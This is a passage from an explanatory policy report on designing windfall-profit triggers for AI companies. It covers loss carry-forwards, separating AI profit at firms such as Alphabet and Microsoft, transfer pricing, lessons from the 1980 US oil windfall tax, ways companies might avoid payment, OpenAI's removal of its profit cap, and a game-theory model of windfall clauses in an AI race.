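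This works only if the company pays the same rate on its windfall every year. Under the Windfall Function, a deduction is worth nothing in a year when profit is below the threshold, 1 cent on the dollar in the next bracket and 20 cents in the one above. A company could therefore gain by moving costs into its most profitable years. If a trigger has brackets, the contract should set the write-off periods in advance, say five years for all research and chips, and apply them to every company that signs. Fixed periods would avoid arguments over each chip and model, much as Congress's fixed formula did for declining oil fields, though some chips would last longer and some models would be obsolete in months.

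### Should past losses count?

An AI company may lose money for a decade and then have one very profitable year. A trigger based on a normal return should subtract the earlier losses from that year's profit. Otherwise, it treats the recovery of money investors have already spent as a windfall.

Suppose the invented company lost $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion in the three years before it made its $60 billion. The next table applies several countries' rules to its profit, before subtracting any baseline. US income tax lets companies carry losses forward indefinitely, but without adding interest, and the losses can offset at most 80% of a later year's income.

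| Rule for past losses | Profit that counts this year | Losses left for later |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the oil windfall tax | $60 billion | None |
| Carry forward without interest, up to 80% of profit, as in US income tax | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Carry forward with 10% interest | Nothing | $10.5 billion |
| The same, with all deductions capped at 90% of revenue, as for Australian gas | $20 billion | $30.5 billion |
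| Refund in the year of the loss, as in Norway | $60 billion | None |

For a trigger with a low baseline, the fairest rule is to carry losses forward with interest, and the Australian cap would ensure that some money arrives while those losses are being used up. The interest rate should be close to the normal return, because a higher one can keep a profitable company from ever paying. Losses that investors covered with new money should count either as losses or as part of the company's capital, not both.

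The case for a loss carry-forward is weaker under the Windfall Function, which already exempts roughly the first $117 billion of profit every year, far more than the invented company's losses in its three bad years combined. A carry-forward would mostly delay the small early payments that O'Keefe and his colleagues wanted companies to get used to making.

Any carry-forward should also exclude losses that exist only on paper, which made up most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026. If carried forward for five years at 10% interest, its $1.26 billion operating loss would shelter about $2 billion of profit. The net loss would shelter about $167 billion, although Anthropic never spent most of that money and its investors had no need to earn it back.

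## How can the profit due to AI be told apart from a company's other profit?

A trigger can count all the profit of a company that sells little except AI, because almost all of it comes from AI. Separating the AI profit from the rest at a company like Alphabet, which owns Google, requires a convention, and reasonable conventions give answers that differ by tens of billions of dollars. A trigger that counts the whole company's operating profit avoids this problem but includes some profit unrelated to AI.

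This question rarely arose for oil, because each barrel came from a known well. Shell and the IRS could argue about which costs belonged to Shell's wells, but not about which oil came from them. Profit due to AI is harder to separate, because the same model can answer a paying customer, help choose the adverts on a results page and write code for the company's own engineers.

### What company accounts show

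Anthropic and OpenAI are the simplest cases because they make money by selling access to their models, but their accounts leave out the profit that other companies make from the same AI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and it spent about 58% of that on computing and infrastructure, according to the investment research site Sacra. If its suppliers had charged 10% less, Anthropic's profit that quarter would have been almost $1 billion higher, and the suppliers' profit would have been lower by the same amount.

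Alphabet divides its business into Google Services (mainly search, YouTube and advertising), Google Cloud, and a group of smaller ventures. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's operating income for the third quarter of 2026 as $11.12 billion, out of $40.58 billion for the whole company. This is the closest figure in the results to an AI profit, but it includes ordinary data storage and office software and leaves out AI's effect on search. Search revenue rose 12%, or about $7 billion, in a year. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was driving growth in the number of searches, and S&P Global (2026) reports that managers also credit AI with better targeting of adverts. But search revenue grew every year before Google added AI answers, so AI can't account for all of the $7 billion.

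Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", outside every segment, according to its *FAQs and General Information*. When a business pays to use Gemini, Google's main model, through Google Cloud, the sale adds to that segment's profit, but most of the cost of developing Gemini isn't subtracted from it.

Microsoft redrew its segments in October 2026, its biggest such change since 2015 (杨 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*). The new "Agents and Infra" segment made $40.56 billion of operating income, 88% of the company's total. It contains Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, but also server licences and subscriptions to Microsoft 365, which includes Word and Excel. Search and advertising, which also use AI, are in the other segment. A trigger that treated all of the "Agents and Infra" segment's income as AI income would therefore count an office's spreadsheet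 subscription. US accounting rules base segments on how managers run the business, so managers can redraw them again.

Meta reports its headsets and smart glasses separately from its apps. It uses most of its AI inside the apps to choose posts and adverts, so its accounts contain no figure for AI profit.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, can easily show where its money comes from. By its accounts, data centres brought in about 90% of its revenue in the year to January 2026, and most of those chips run AI. A drafter would still have to decide whether a supplier should owe anything. The oil windfall tax fell only on people with a share in the oil, so companies that rented out drilling rigs owed nothing, though they also did well in the boom. Copying that choice for AI would exempt Nvidia, which has gained the most so far and made $141 billion before tax in the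 same year.

### Why no division is the correct one

Suppose a search company made $100 billion in profit last year. It adds a language model to its results page and makes $130 billion this year. If it had owned the model but no search engine, it could have made $10 billion by renting the model out. About 60% of its spending on research and computers now goes to AI. The last column applies a trigger that takes 20% of AI profit above $25 billion.

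| Convention | AI profit | Other profit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets whatever search would not have earned alone | $30 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Search gets whatever AI would not have earned alone | $10 billion | $120 billion | Nothing |
| Each gets what it would have earned alone, plus half of the rest | $20 billion | $110 billion | Nothing |
| Divide profit in proportion to spending | $78 billion | $52 billion | $10.6 billion |

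Search alone would have earned $100 billion and AI alone $10 billion. The remaining $20 billion exists only because the company has both, and would disappear if it lacked either one. The same reasoning could therefore attribute all of the $20 billion to AI or all of it to search, and the first two rows differ only in which one is counted last.

That makes the problem different from estimating what an old oil field would have produced without steam or chemical injections. Congress's formula could be badly wrong, but there was a true number, and an engineer could have come close to it by leaving a similar field alone. No experiment would reveal how much of the $20 billion belongs to AI, because even an accountant who knew every figure in the table, including what each business would have earned alone, would still have to choose a rule for dividing the profit.

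The $100 billion is debatable too. If the company had not added AI but its rivals had, some of its users might have left, and it might have made only $70 billion this year. By that comparison, the profit due to AI is $60 billion. Many large companies would say their AI spending is partly defensive, so this comparison is at least as reasonable as the one with last year's profit.

In a real company, more than two things contribute jointly to the profit, such as research, data, brand and distribution. A search company's AI model, for example, may have learned from years of users' searches, which cost the company almost nothing to collect and don't appear as an asset in its accounts. People may have seen the new AI feature because the company had paid phone makers to make its search engine the default, and tried it because they already trusted the brand.

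A contract could still pick a convention, such as the equal split in the third row. But applying it would require the $100 billion and $10 billion figures every year. Once the two businesses had merged, neither figure would appear in audited accounts, so the company would supply both estimates.

### Transfer pricing

Tax authorities have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. When one part of a multinational group sells to another, the group sets the price, and this transfer price determines which part, and so which country, records the profit. The standard rule requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would. This works tolerably well for crude oil, which has a market price to compare against, but much less well for intangible inputs such as trained models and know-how, because a company rarely sells its best ones to outsiders.

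Suppose an American lab licenses its model to an Irish subsidiary, which sells it abroad. The subsidiary takes in $50 billion and spends $10 billion running the model. It keeps a profit of $30 billion if it pays its parent a royalty of 20% of sales, but only $10 billion if the royalty is 60%. The group makes $40 billion either way, and its researchers, data centres and customers stay where they are.

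The companies can also disagree with a tax authority about what the subsidiary is buying. If it is buying a service, the use of a model on the parent's computers, the parent might charge its costs plus a modest mark-up. If it is licensing the model itself, it should pay a price based on the model's value, which could be many times more. The OECD is rewriting its guidance on how to distinguish the two, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier in *No Summer Vacation (Yet) From Multilateral Tax Initiatives* (2026). The draft also explains when companies should price valuable services by a method other than cost plus a mark-up.

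The OECD has special rules for "hard-to-value intangibles", which have no reliable comparable sales at the time of the deal and whose future income is highly uncertain. The rights to a half-trained model would probably qualify. If the intangible later earns far more than the companies forecast, the tax authority can treat that as evidence that the price was too low. The company can defend its price by showing that it forecast carefully and that nobody could have foreseen what happened. The authority also generally leaves the price alone if hindsight would change it by no more than 20%. Since 1986, American law has similarly required payments for intangibles to be in line with the income they produce, which lets the IRS revisit a price years later.

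Hindsight makes it harder for a company to transfer a valuable asset at too low a price, but the asset can still be difficult to value. In 2010 Facebook gave an Irish subsidiary rights to use its technology outside the United States and Canada, and valued what it had contributed at about $6.3 billion. The IRS eventually argued for almost $20 billion, and in 2025 the US Tax Court decided on about $7.8 billion. The decision came 15 years after the deal, even though the court could demand documents and hear experts, powers that the charities waiting for an AI windfall would lack.

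Consolidated accounts remove the problem because they treat a parent and the companies it controls as one business. Payments between them cancel out, so the Irish royalty does not affect the group's $40 billion. If a trigger applied only to an "AI division" or to profit in one country, the royalty would again be the main point of dispute.

### When cloud firms invest in their customers

Consolidation doesn't help when AI profit is divided between separate companies that do a lot of business with each other. In April 2026 Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $20 billion of it dependent on milestones, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Google also invests in Anthropic and sells it computing.

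Suppose a cloud firm invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on computing from the cloud firm. Providing the computing costs $6 billion, so the cloud firm reports a profit of $4 billion. If they had priced the same computing at $7 billion, the cloud firm would have made $1 billion and the developer's costs would have been $3 billion lower. Their combined profit would be the same, but a trigger based on the developer's profit would count $3 billion more of it.

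Transfer pricing rules would not usually apply to such a deal, because they cover companies under common control. Anthropic's filing says the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly "strategic business partners", and a non-voting stake falls well short of control. Most of the prices also have an innocent explanation, since Anthropic buys from several suppliers and wants to pay as little as it can. Still, for years its contracts will affect how much of the income from its models shows up as its own profit. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), its draft prospectus put its computing commitments at $518 billion, most of which it cannot cancel. By the time of the public filing a month later, Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

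The investments can distort profit much more than the prices can. When a developer's value rises, its investors record a gain on their stakes. Alphabet recorded a gain of $99.03 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on holdings that included SpaceX and Anthropic, and a loss of $8.66 billion in the next quarter, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). Under the Windfall Function, that gain alone would have used up about 85% of a company's $117 billion allowance for the year.

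The effect ran the other way at Anthropic, where the rising value of its notes and similar financing caused most of its net loss in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes the general pattern: the investor's gain is a charge to the company that issued the financing. Alphabet's gain and Anthropic's charge don't match exactly, because Alphabet also gained on SpaceX and other investors hold some of Anthropic's notes. But good news about an AI company can raise its investor's measured profit and lower the company's own.

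If Anthropic does earn these profits, a trigger could also count them twice, first as Alphabet's gain when investors come to expect them and again when Anthropic earns them. Operating profit avoids both problems because it leaves out gains and losses on stakes in other companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating income rose 30% while its net income fell 24%, mostly because of the change in the value of its investments. Microsoft already reports a profit figure that excludes its gains and losses on OpenAI. These were a $207 million gain in the same quarter and a $3.09 billion loss a year earlier (Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026)).

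If Alphabet sold its Anthropic shares for many times what it paid, operating profit would not include the gain. A contract could add the gain to operating profit in the year of the sale, but it would then have to exempt Anthropic's later profits to the same extent, or some profit would be counted twice.

### Counting the whole group, as Pillar One does

The best-developed attempt to tax large companies without sorting their profit by product is the OECD's Pillar One. Its main part, Amount A, was a plan to let the countries where a company's customers live tax some of its profit, even if the company has no office there. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* gives the example of Google, which pays more than 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States but generates less than half of its revenue there.

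Amount A would apply to groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. It would start with the group's consolidated accounts, leave out gains and losses on shareholdings, and treat profit up to 10% of revenue as ordinary. The countries where the sales take place could tax a quarter of the rest, divided in proportion to those sales. The hypothetical AI company used earlier, with $200 billion of revenue and $60 billion of profit, has $40 billion of profit above the 10% line, and Amount A would reallocate $10 billion of it. A country with a tenth of the sales could tax $1 billion.

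The plan mostly moves taxing rights from one country to another, so it isn't a windfall tax. VATupdate's *OECD publishes multilateral treaty to replace national digital services taxes* (2023) gives official estimates that it would reallocate about $200 billion of profit and raise $17 billion to $32 billion of extra tax a year.

The history of the OECD's Pillar One tax proposal is more useful to people drafting an AI trigger than its rates. In 2020 the negotiators wanted to cover only automated digital services and consumer-facing businesses, so they had to decide which of a company's activities were digital enough to count. In 2021 they dropped those categories and chose companies by size and profit margin instead. They made one exception: if a whole group did not qualify, a segment reported in its published accounts could still qualify by itself. Amazon was the obvious candidate, because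 it combined a high-margin cloud business with low-margin retail. An AI trigger could copy this exception, but the result would depend heavily on how managers divide a company into segments, as Microsoft's new segments show.

A baseline set as a profit margin depends on how a company counts revenue, and companies do this differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while for some such sales OpenAI counts only what it keeps. Suppose the provider keeps $20 and other costs are $50. Profit is $30 under both methods, but if the baseline is a 10% margin, the excess is $20 under Anthropic's method and $22 under OpenAI's. A baseline that is a fixed sum or a share of world output doesn't have this problem.

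Pillar One has not taken effect. The OECD published the treaty in 2023, but it needed US ratification, and Windfall Trust attributes the stall mainly to issues the United States raised. Miller & Chevalier report that by June 2026 the countries involved had chosen to start new talks instead of reviving the treaty, with an OECD progress report due by the end of the year. The countries have since asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* (2026) criticizes the OECD for never saying, in more than ten years, exactly what problem it was solving.

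An AI commitment doesn't need a treaty, so a company could simply sign a contract that borrows the OECD's definitions. Fairness is a harder objection to counting the whole group's profit. Apple would pay out of its profits from phones, and a group with a loss-making AI business could set those losses against unrelated profits. SpaceX, for example, owns both the AI developer xAI and a rocket business. A drafter can reduce the unfairness by counting only growth in profit since a date before the AI boom, as in the comparison of Alphabet's 2025 profit with its 2021 to 2024 average. This excludes profit that AI could not have caused.

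### Counting only AI developers, or taxing use

A law could instead name the companies it covers, or cover any company that trains models above a certain size and earns most of its revenue from them. Nobody would then have to divide a conglomerate's profit. But most of today's AI profits go to companies outside that group. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make theirs from the infrastructure behind AI and the products that distribute it. A list of developers would include Anthropic, which had an operating loss, but not Nvidia, which had a $141 billion profit. Adding Alphabet would again require deciding which part of the company counts.

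The list works better for voluntary promises, because a company puts itself on the list by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI have made commitments based on their own shares, and neither needs to separate AI profit from other profit to keep them. A conglomerate would first have to create a company to hold its AI before it could do the same for AI alone, and transfer prices would then determine what that company earned.

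A tax on the use of AI wouldn't require working out who earned what profit, but it would need a unit to tax. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that anyone can define a token well enough, because software can easily divide and rearrange tokens. A tax on the price customers pay would be easier to define, but it would miss AI that people use for free, such as AI answers on a search page.

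A token tax would also reach the wrong people. Gordon and Patel note that it falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and that its cost can spread across the economy when businesses use AI to make other things. A bakery that plans its deliveries with AI would pay the tax and might raise the price of bread. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Future tax policy*, therefore separate AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use in production, which they treat as productive investment. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) Sales taxes in many countries already make that distinction by refunding the tax businesses pay on their purchases. Even a perfect tax on use would still be an excise rather than a windfall trigger.

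### Gains that go to AI's users

Some of the largest gains from AI may go to the companies that use it rather than to developers or suppliers. Suppose a bank pays $1 billion a year for AI that saves it $5 billion in wages and other costs. The developer makes $200 million on the sale, and the bank is $4 billion better off. A trigger on AI developers would count the $200 million but miss the bank's gain. The Windfall Function could count that gain only if the bank signed up to it and the bank's total profit passed $117 billion.

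If other banks buy the same AI and compete for customers, they will pass most of the savings on in cheaper loans and lower fees. Then no company has a windfall that could set off a trigger. When oil prices rose, by contrast, drivers and factories paid more, and a tax on producers could reach much of that extra money. Gordon and Patel would rather improve taxes on capital income in general than single out AI. That would reach both the bank's and the developer's extra profit without anyone having to decide how much of it came from AI.

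## How could a company avoid the trigger or change it before it pays?

A company can escape a windfall payment by making its profit look smaller, by moving the profit to a business its promise does not cover, or by changing the promise before it comes due. Oil producers found it fairly hard to hide a windfall because the buyer of the oil usually collected the tax and reported the price, but an AI company's customers don't see its profit the way a refiner saw the price of a barrel. A company can also change its promise before anyone tries to collect, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it dropped its cap on what investors could earn while it was still losing money.

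### How the government collected the oil tax

The first purchaser of a barrel, usually a refiner, withheld the tax and deposited it for the Treasury. The purchaser knew the price, and the well's operator had to certify the oil's tier and base price every month. Producers who wanted a lower rate or an exemption had to certify that they qualified, under penalty of perjury.

Logan explains that, under the rules of September 1980, a refiner that received no certificate from the operator had to treat the oil as tier 1, tax it at 70%, and use a base price of only $11.01 before adjusting for inflation. On a $30 barrel of newly discovered oil, it would have withheld $13.29 instead of $4.04. The producer could recover the difference, but only later.

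Purchasers also sent yearly totals to the producers and to the IRS. The IRS could therefore check a producer's figures against a purchaser's, and it had far fewer purchasers than producers to watch. A GAO report on Alaskan oil counted 500 to 600 first purchasers for the million or so producers.

The system was weaker for the largest companies. Integrated companies, which produced and refined oil, generally deposited their own tax, and much of their oil never went through an outside sale. In most places the IRS could look at the price of similar oil sold nearby. But Alaska's Sadlerochit reservoir had no sizable market nearby, so producers started from the price of comparable oil in places such as the Gulf Coast and subtracted the cost of getting their oil there.

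GAO found that the companies disagreed about which oil to compare theirs with, when to value it, and which costs to subtract. Deductions for oil lost or burned as fuel along the pipeline ranged from about 5 to 10 cents a barrel. The tax applied to about 1.3 million barrels a day from the reservoir, so a 5-cent difference on all of them was worth about $17 million a year in tax. Federal regulators had also held hearings for six years on what the pipeline's owners could charge, without reaching a decision.

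Even a published price could be disputed. According to GAO's *California Crude Oil* (1988), oil companies had sold large quantities at the posted prices, but California and the city of Long Beach accused the major companies of conspiring to keep those prices low.

### What government auditors found

The first warning was about the government's own oil. GAO reported in *Federal Government Efforts To Administer the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act* (1981) that the Geological Survey, which then collected royalties on oil from federal land, was not calculating or depositing the windfall tax and had filed blank returns for the first quarter of 1981. The agency relied almost entirely on figures from the oil companies and made little effort to verify them, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Royalty Collections* (1981).

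Congress had expected the tax to raise $10.9 billion in calendar 1980, but Treasury figures showed deposits of $6.8 billion. GAO could not tell how much of the gap came from underpayment, because the IRS had not finished processing the returns and purchasers did not yet have to send producers yearly statements.

Three years later, GAO's *IRS' Administration of the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act of 1980* (1984) concluded that the IRS had made good progress, even though it had received no extra money for the tax. The IRS still needed better ways to choose which operators to examine and to check refund claims under the net income limitation. It also had trouble making sure that someone had paid the tax on the first sale when traders had resold the oil many times.

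GAO also thought "tank bottom" oil, the residue left in storage tanks, could be used to evade the tax. The Treasury drafted rules to address this but dropped them in January 1986 because falling prices had left no windfall to tax. Congress never acted on GAO's suggestion that courts combine appeals about the same property, so that its many part-owners would not each litigate the same question.

Some mistakes went against the producers. IRS figures for the first quarter of 1984 include $59 million of net reductions for earlier quarters, which means that purchasers had, on balance, withheld too much tax.

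### Who could check an AI company?

An AI company's customers could withhold a percentage of what they pay, and a cloud provider that resells its models could do this for thousands of customers at once. But customers and cloud providers know only the price, and checking a profit also requires knowing the company's costs. Withholding on sales would have taken money from Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026, when it had an operating loss, and someone would have had to refund that money.

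The company's auditor could check the windfall calculation, since it already examines the accounts, but the company pays the auditor, and auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. A common rule of thumb treats errors below about 5% of pre-tax profit as too small to matter, which is $3 billion for the invented company with a $60 billion profit. If the company owed 20% of its profit above a baseline, understating its profit by that much would cost the recipients $600 million. The contract could require an audit specifically of the windfall calculation, with a much lower limit for errors.

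A listed company also has to publish its results in securities filings, and its executives can face penalties for certifying false ones. Private companies publish far less. Investors mostly worry about overstated profits, whereas a company avoiding a windfall payment would understate them. But managers usually want to show shareholders a high profit, so a trigger should use the figure that investors follow most closely. A company that hid a windfall would then also disappoint its investors.

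The recipient's best protection would be its own right to inspect the company's books. Contracts for patent and music royalties often include this right, and may make the company pay for the inspection if it reveals a large underpayment. An AI contract could also copy the oil tax's rule for missing certificates. If the company refused to hand over its records, half its revenue could be treated as profit. The invented company, with $200 billion of revenue, would then have to pay as if it had made $100 billion instead of $60 billion.

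Payment in shares needs the least checking. An independent trustee could hold the shares from the start and release them to the recipient when a published share price passed a milestone. The trustee would be the nearest AI equivalent of the refiner that withheld the oil tax, because the company would no longer hold the shares.

### Moving the profit out of reach

O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways a company that had signed the Windfall Clause might avoid paying, such as letting a related company earn the profit. They reply that the contract can bind the parent company and add up the profits of all its subsidiaries, as consolidated accounts already do. Moving profits to escape a payment could also break the law on fraudulent transfers.

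That reply works while one company controls the others, but it doesn't cover a company that splits in two and gives its shareholders stock in both halves. With a world economy of $117 trillion, a company with $2.34 trillion in profit would owe about $245 billion under the Windfall Function. Two separate companies with half that profit each would owe about $21 billion in total. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind both successors and apply the brackets to their combined profit.

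The company could also pay out its profit as dividends, leaving nothing for the windfall recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a company may pay dividends only from its surplus, which is what remains after subtracting its debts and legal capital, and that a binding windfall payment is a debt. They admit that this protection fails if the promise is not legally binding.

A company could also pay out its cash as dividends before the windfall payment becomes a debt, which may not happen until it has earned the year's profit. Dividends don't reduce profit, so it would still owe the same amount, but it would have less cash to pay it. The oil tax left less time for this because integrated companies deposited estimated tax twice a month, nine days after each half-month ended. An AI contract could require quarterly instalments.

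A company might also sell its AI to a buyer that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would itself count as profit. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. If the company sold it for $2 trillion, the clause would take two-thirds of the price and leave shareholders about $670 billion. Shareholders should therefore refuse any price below $3 trillion, and at $3 trillion the recipients lose nothing.

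But this assumes that everybody knows what the AI is worth. Suppose a half-finished model has a one-in-ten chance of earning $1 trillion in a single year, and otherwise earns nothing. A buyer might pay about $100 billion for it. If the seller had no other profit, the sale would leave it below the $117 billion at which payments start. If the model then succeeded, the buyer would keep the whole trillion, while the original company would have owed $8.8 billion if it had not sold.

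The buyer could also acquire the whole company instead of its models. The company's shareholders would receive the price directly, so the company would record no profit from the sale. The new owner could then leave the old company bound by its promise and train the next model in another of its companies. To prevent this, the contract would have to require any buyer to take on the promise for its whole corporate group.

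O'Keefe and colleagues treat a company's spending to keep its profits low as a result of poor design, such as a sudden jump in the total owed. The Windfall Function has no such jumps, so a company in its 20% bracket would lose 80 cents of every dollar it wasted.

Their example of waste is unnecessary capital spending, but spending on research and pay would cut the year's profit faster than buying chips. Pay is the bigger problem when the people who run the company also own much of it. Ignoring income tax, owners keep 80 cents of each dollar of profit in the 20% bracket, but they keep the full dollar if it is paid to them as a bonus. Outside shareholders would object to very large bonuses, but a company with few outside shareholders might need a rule like the one in a 2022 oil bill, which added bonuses back to the income it taxed.

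O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim to have found every loophole. They also worry that a company rich enough to owe a windfall could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement and making the company pay the recipients' legal fees.

### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI, which had been a nonprofit, set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it expected to set lower caps for later rounds.

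OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025 and gave investors ordinary shares. In December 2024 it had said that it needed far more money than it once expected, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional shares. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many good companies.

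The need for money was a real problem, and O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that investors might prefer companies that had made no such promise. Altman's argument is less convincing. If competition keeps profits down, few investors will reach the limit of 100 times their money, so the cap costs them little. Removing it is valuable to them mainly because their gains might be enormous, which is the situation the cap was designed for.

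In exchange, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and a warrant. Suppose the investors' caps had totaled $1 trillion. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old arrangement, while a 26% stake would be worth $312 billion. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement, while the stake would be worth $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. The new arrangement therefore leaves the Foundation better off in ordinary outcomes but probably much worse off if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable.

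OpenAI could remove the cap because the public, which the cap was supposed to benefit, had no vote on the change and no contract. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors and employees gained from removing it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan and let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions.

### What makes a promise hard to change

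| Form of the promise | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | The government, against every company the law covers |
| Contract with an outside recipient | The company and the recipient together | The recipient, in court |
| Company charter | Usually the board and the shareholders | Usually the shareholders |
| Board's discretion | The board | Nobody |

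A statute binds even companies that never agreed to it. A later legislature can rewrite or repeal it, as Congress did with the oil tax, but a company cannot do so alone.

A windfall promise in a charter, a company's founding document, is usually weaker than it looks, because the shareholders who would pay the windfall can vote to remove the promise. It becomes much stronger if the recipient holds a separate class of shares whose rights cannot be changed without that class's consent. Outsiders cannot enforce a promise that leaves the decision to the board, like the further steps of Anthropic's fund.

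A contract would bind a company more firmly than a policy its board could change, but less firmly than a statute. American courts often enforce a pledge to a charity even if the donor receives nothing in return. O'Keefe and colleagues note that some states, including California and New York, also require evidence that somebody acted on the promise. They think setting up an organisation to distribute the money would be enough.

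In Delaware, shareholders would generally have only three years from the signing to sue, and later payments wouldn't restart that period. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a case in which shareholders sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract to charter seven ships for ten years. The court rejected their argument that each payment was a new wrong. A Delaware court would also be reluctant to block payments to a recipient that had done nothing improper.

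O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors may sign because the expected cost is small, and they also estimate that cost. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounting at 10% a year, they value that promise in 2019 at about $650 million, around 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. Their formula discounts too steeply because it multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay instead of dividing by 1.1. The correct figure is nearly $1.1 billion.

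The correction affects the promise's cost less than the timing and probability of the payments do. If the same payments were ten years away and had a 10% chance of happening, the promise would cost about $207 billion, which directors would struggle to justify as spending on goodwill. A company that wants to avoid making the promise can therefore wait until it is too expensive to defend.

Even a sound contract can change if the recipient agrees. A charity owed $50 billion a year might accept $20 billion at once from a company threatening ten years of litigation. The contract could require a court or another independent body to approve any settlement.

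A new windfall tax might also let a company avoid paying under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a suitable windfall tax should replace payments under the clause, so that a company doesn't pay twice, and that an independent body could decide which taxes qualify. The company would then have a reason to lobby for a small tax that qualified. Subtracting the tax from the payment would be safer, because a company that owed $50 billion under the clause and paid $5 billion in windfall tax would still owe $45 billion.

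### Would companies want to leave?

The law matters less if companies would rather keep the promise. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race between AI companies to see when they would join such a clause and stay in it. Each company chooses how much care to take, from none (0) to complete (1). Care slows it down, so its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

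Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of its closest rival in ability, and each company thinks a rival's victory is half as good as its own. In the model, the leader then chooses a care level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster and an expected gain of 40% of the prize.

Suppose all the companies have promised to give most of the prize to good causes, and each values a dollar given away at 70 cents. Losing then matters less to each company, because the same causes get most of the money whoever wins, so a close rival puts less pressure on the leader to rush. A pledge of about 68% of the prize is enough to make complete care the leader's best choice. The leader then gets about 80% of the prize's value, counting the donation at 70 cents on the dollar, which is twice what it expected without the pledge.

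The model also shows why a company might stay but ask for easier terms. If the companies had pledged the whole prize, the leader would get 70% of the prize's value. It would prefer to cut the pledge to 68% and get 80%, but would rather keep the original promise than go back to 40%. Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead, and that a more dangerous race usually gives them more reason to join.

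These results depend on strong assumptions, including that a disaster would hurt all the companies equally and that no company can earn a windfall without risking one. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single American or Chinese lab could block it by refusing. Many of these pledges would also stop being worthwhile if companies valued money they gave away much less than money they kept.

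The model also ends when somebody wins. At that point the danger has passed, and a winner that broke its promise would keep the whole prize instead of 80% of its value. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a company might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They argue that companies with so much to gain from a believable promise have a strong reason to find a way to make one. One way would be to hand over shares before the race is decided, since the winner would then have to take them back instead of just refusing to pay.
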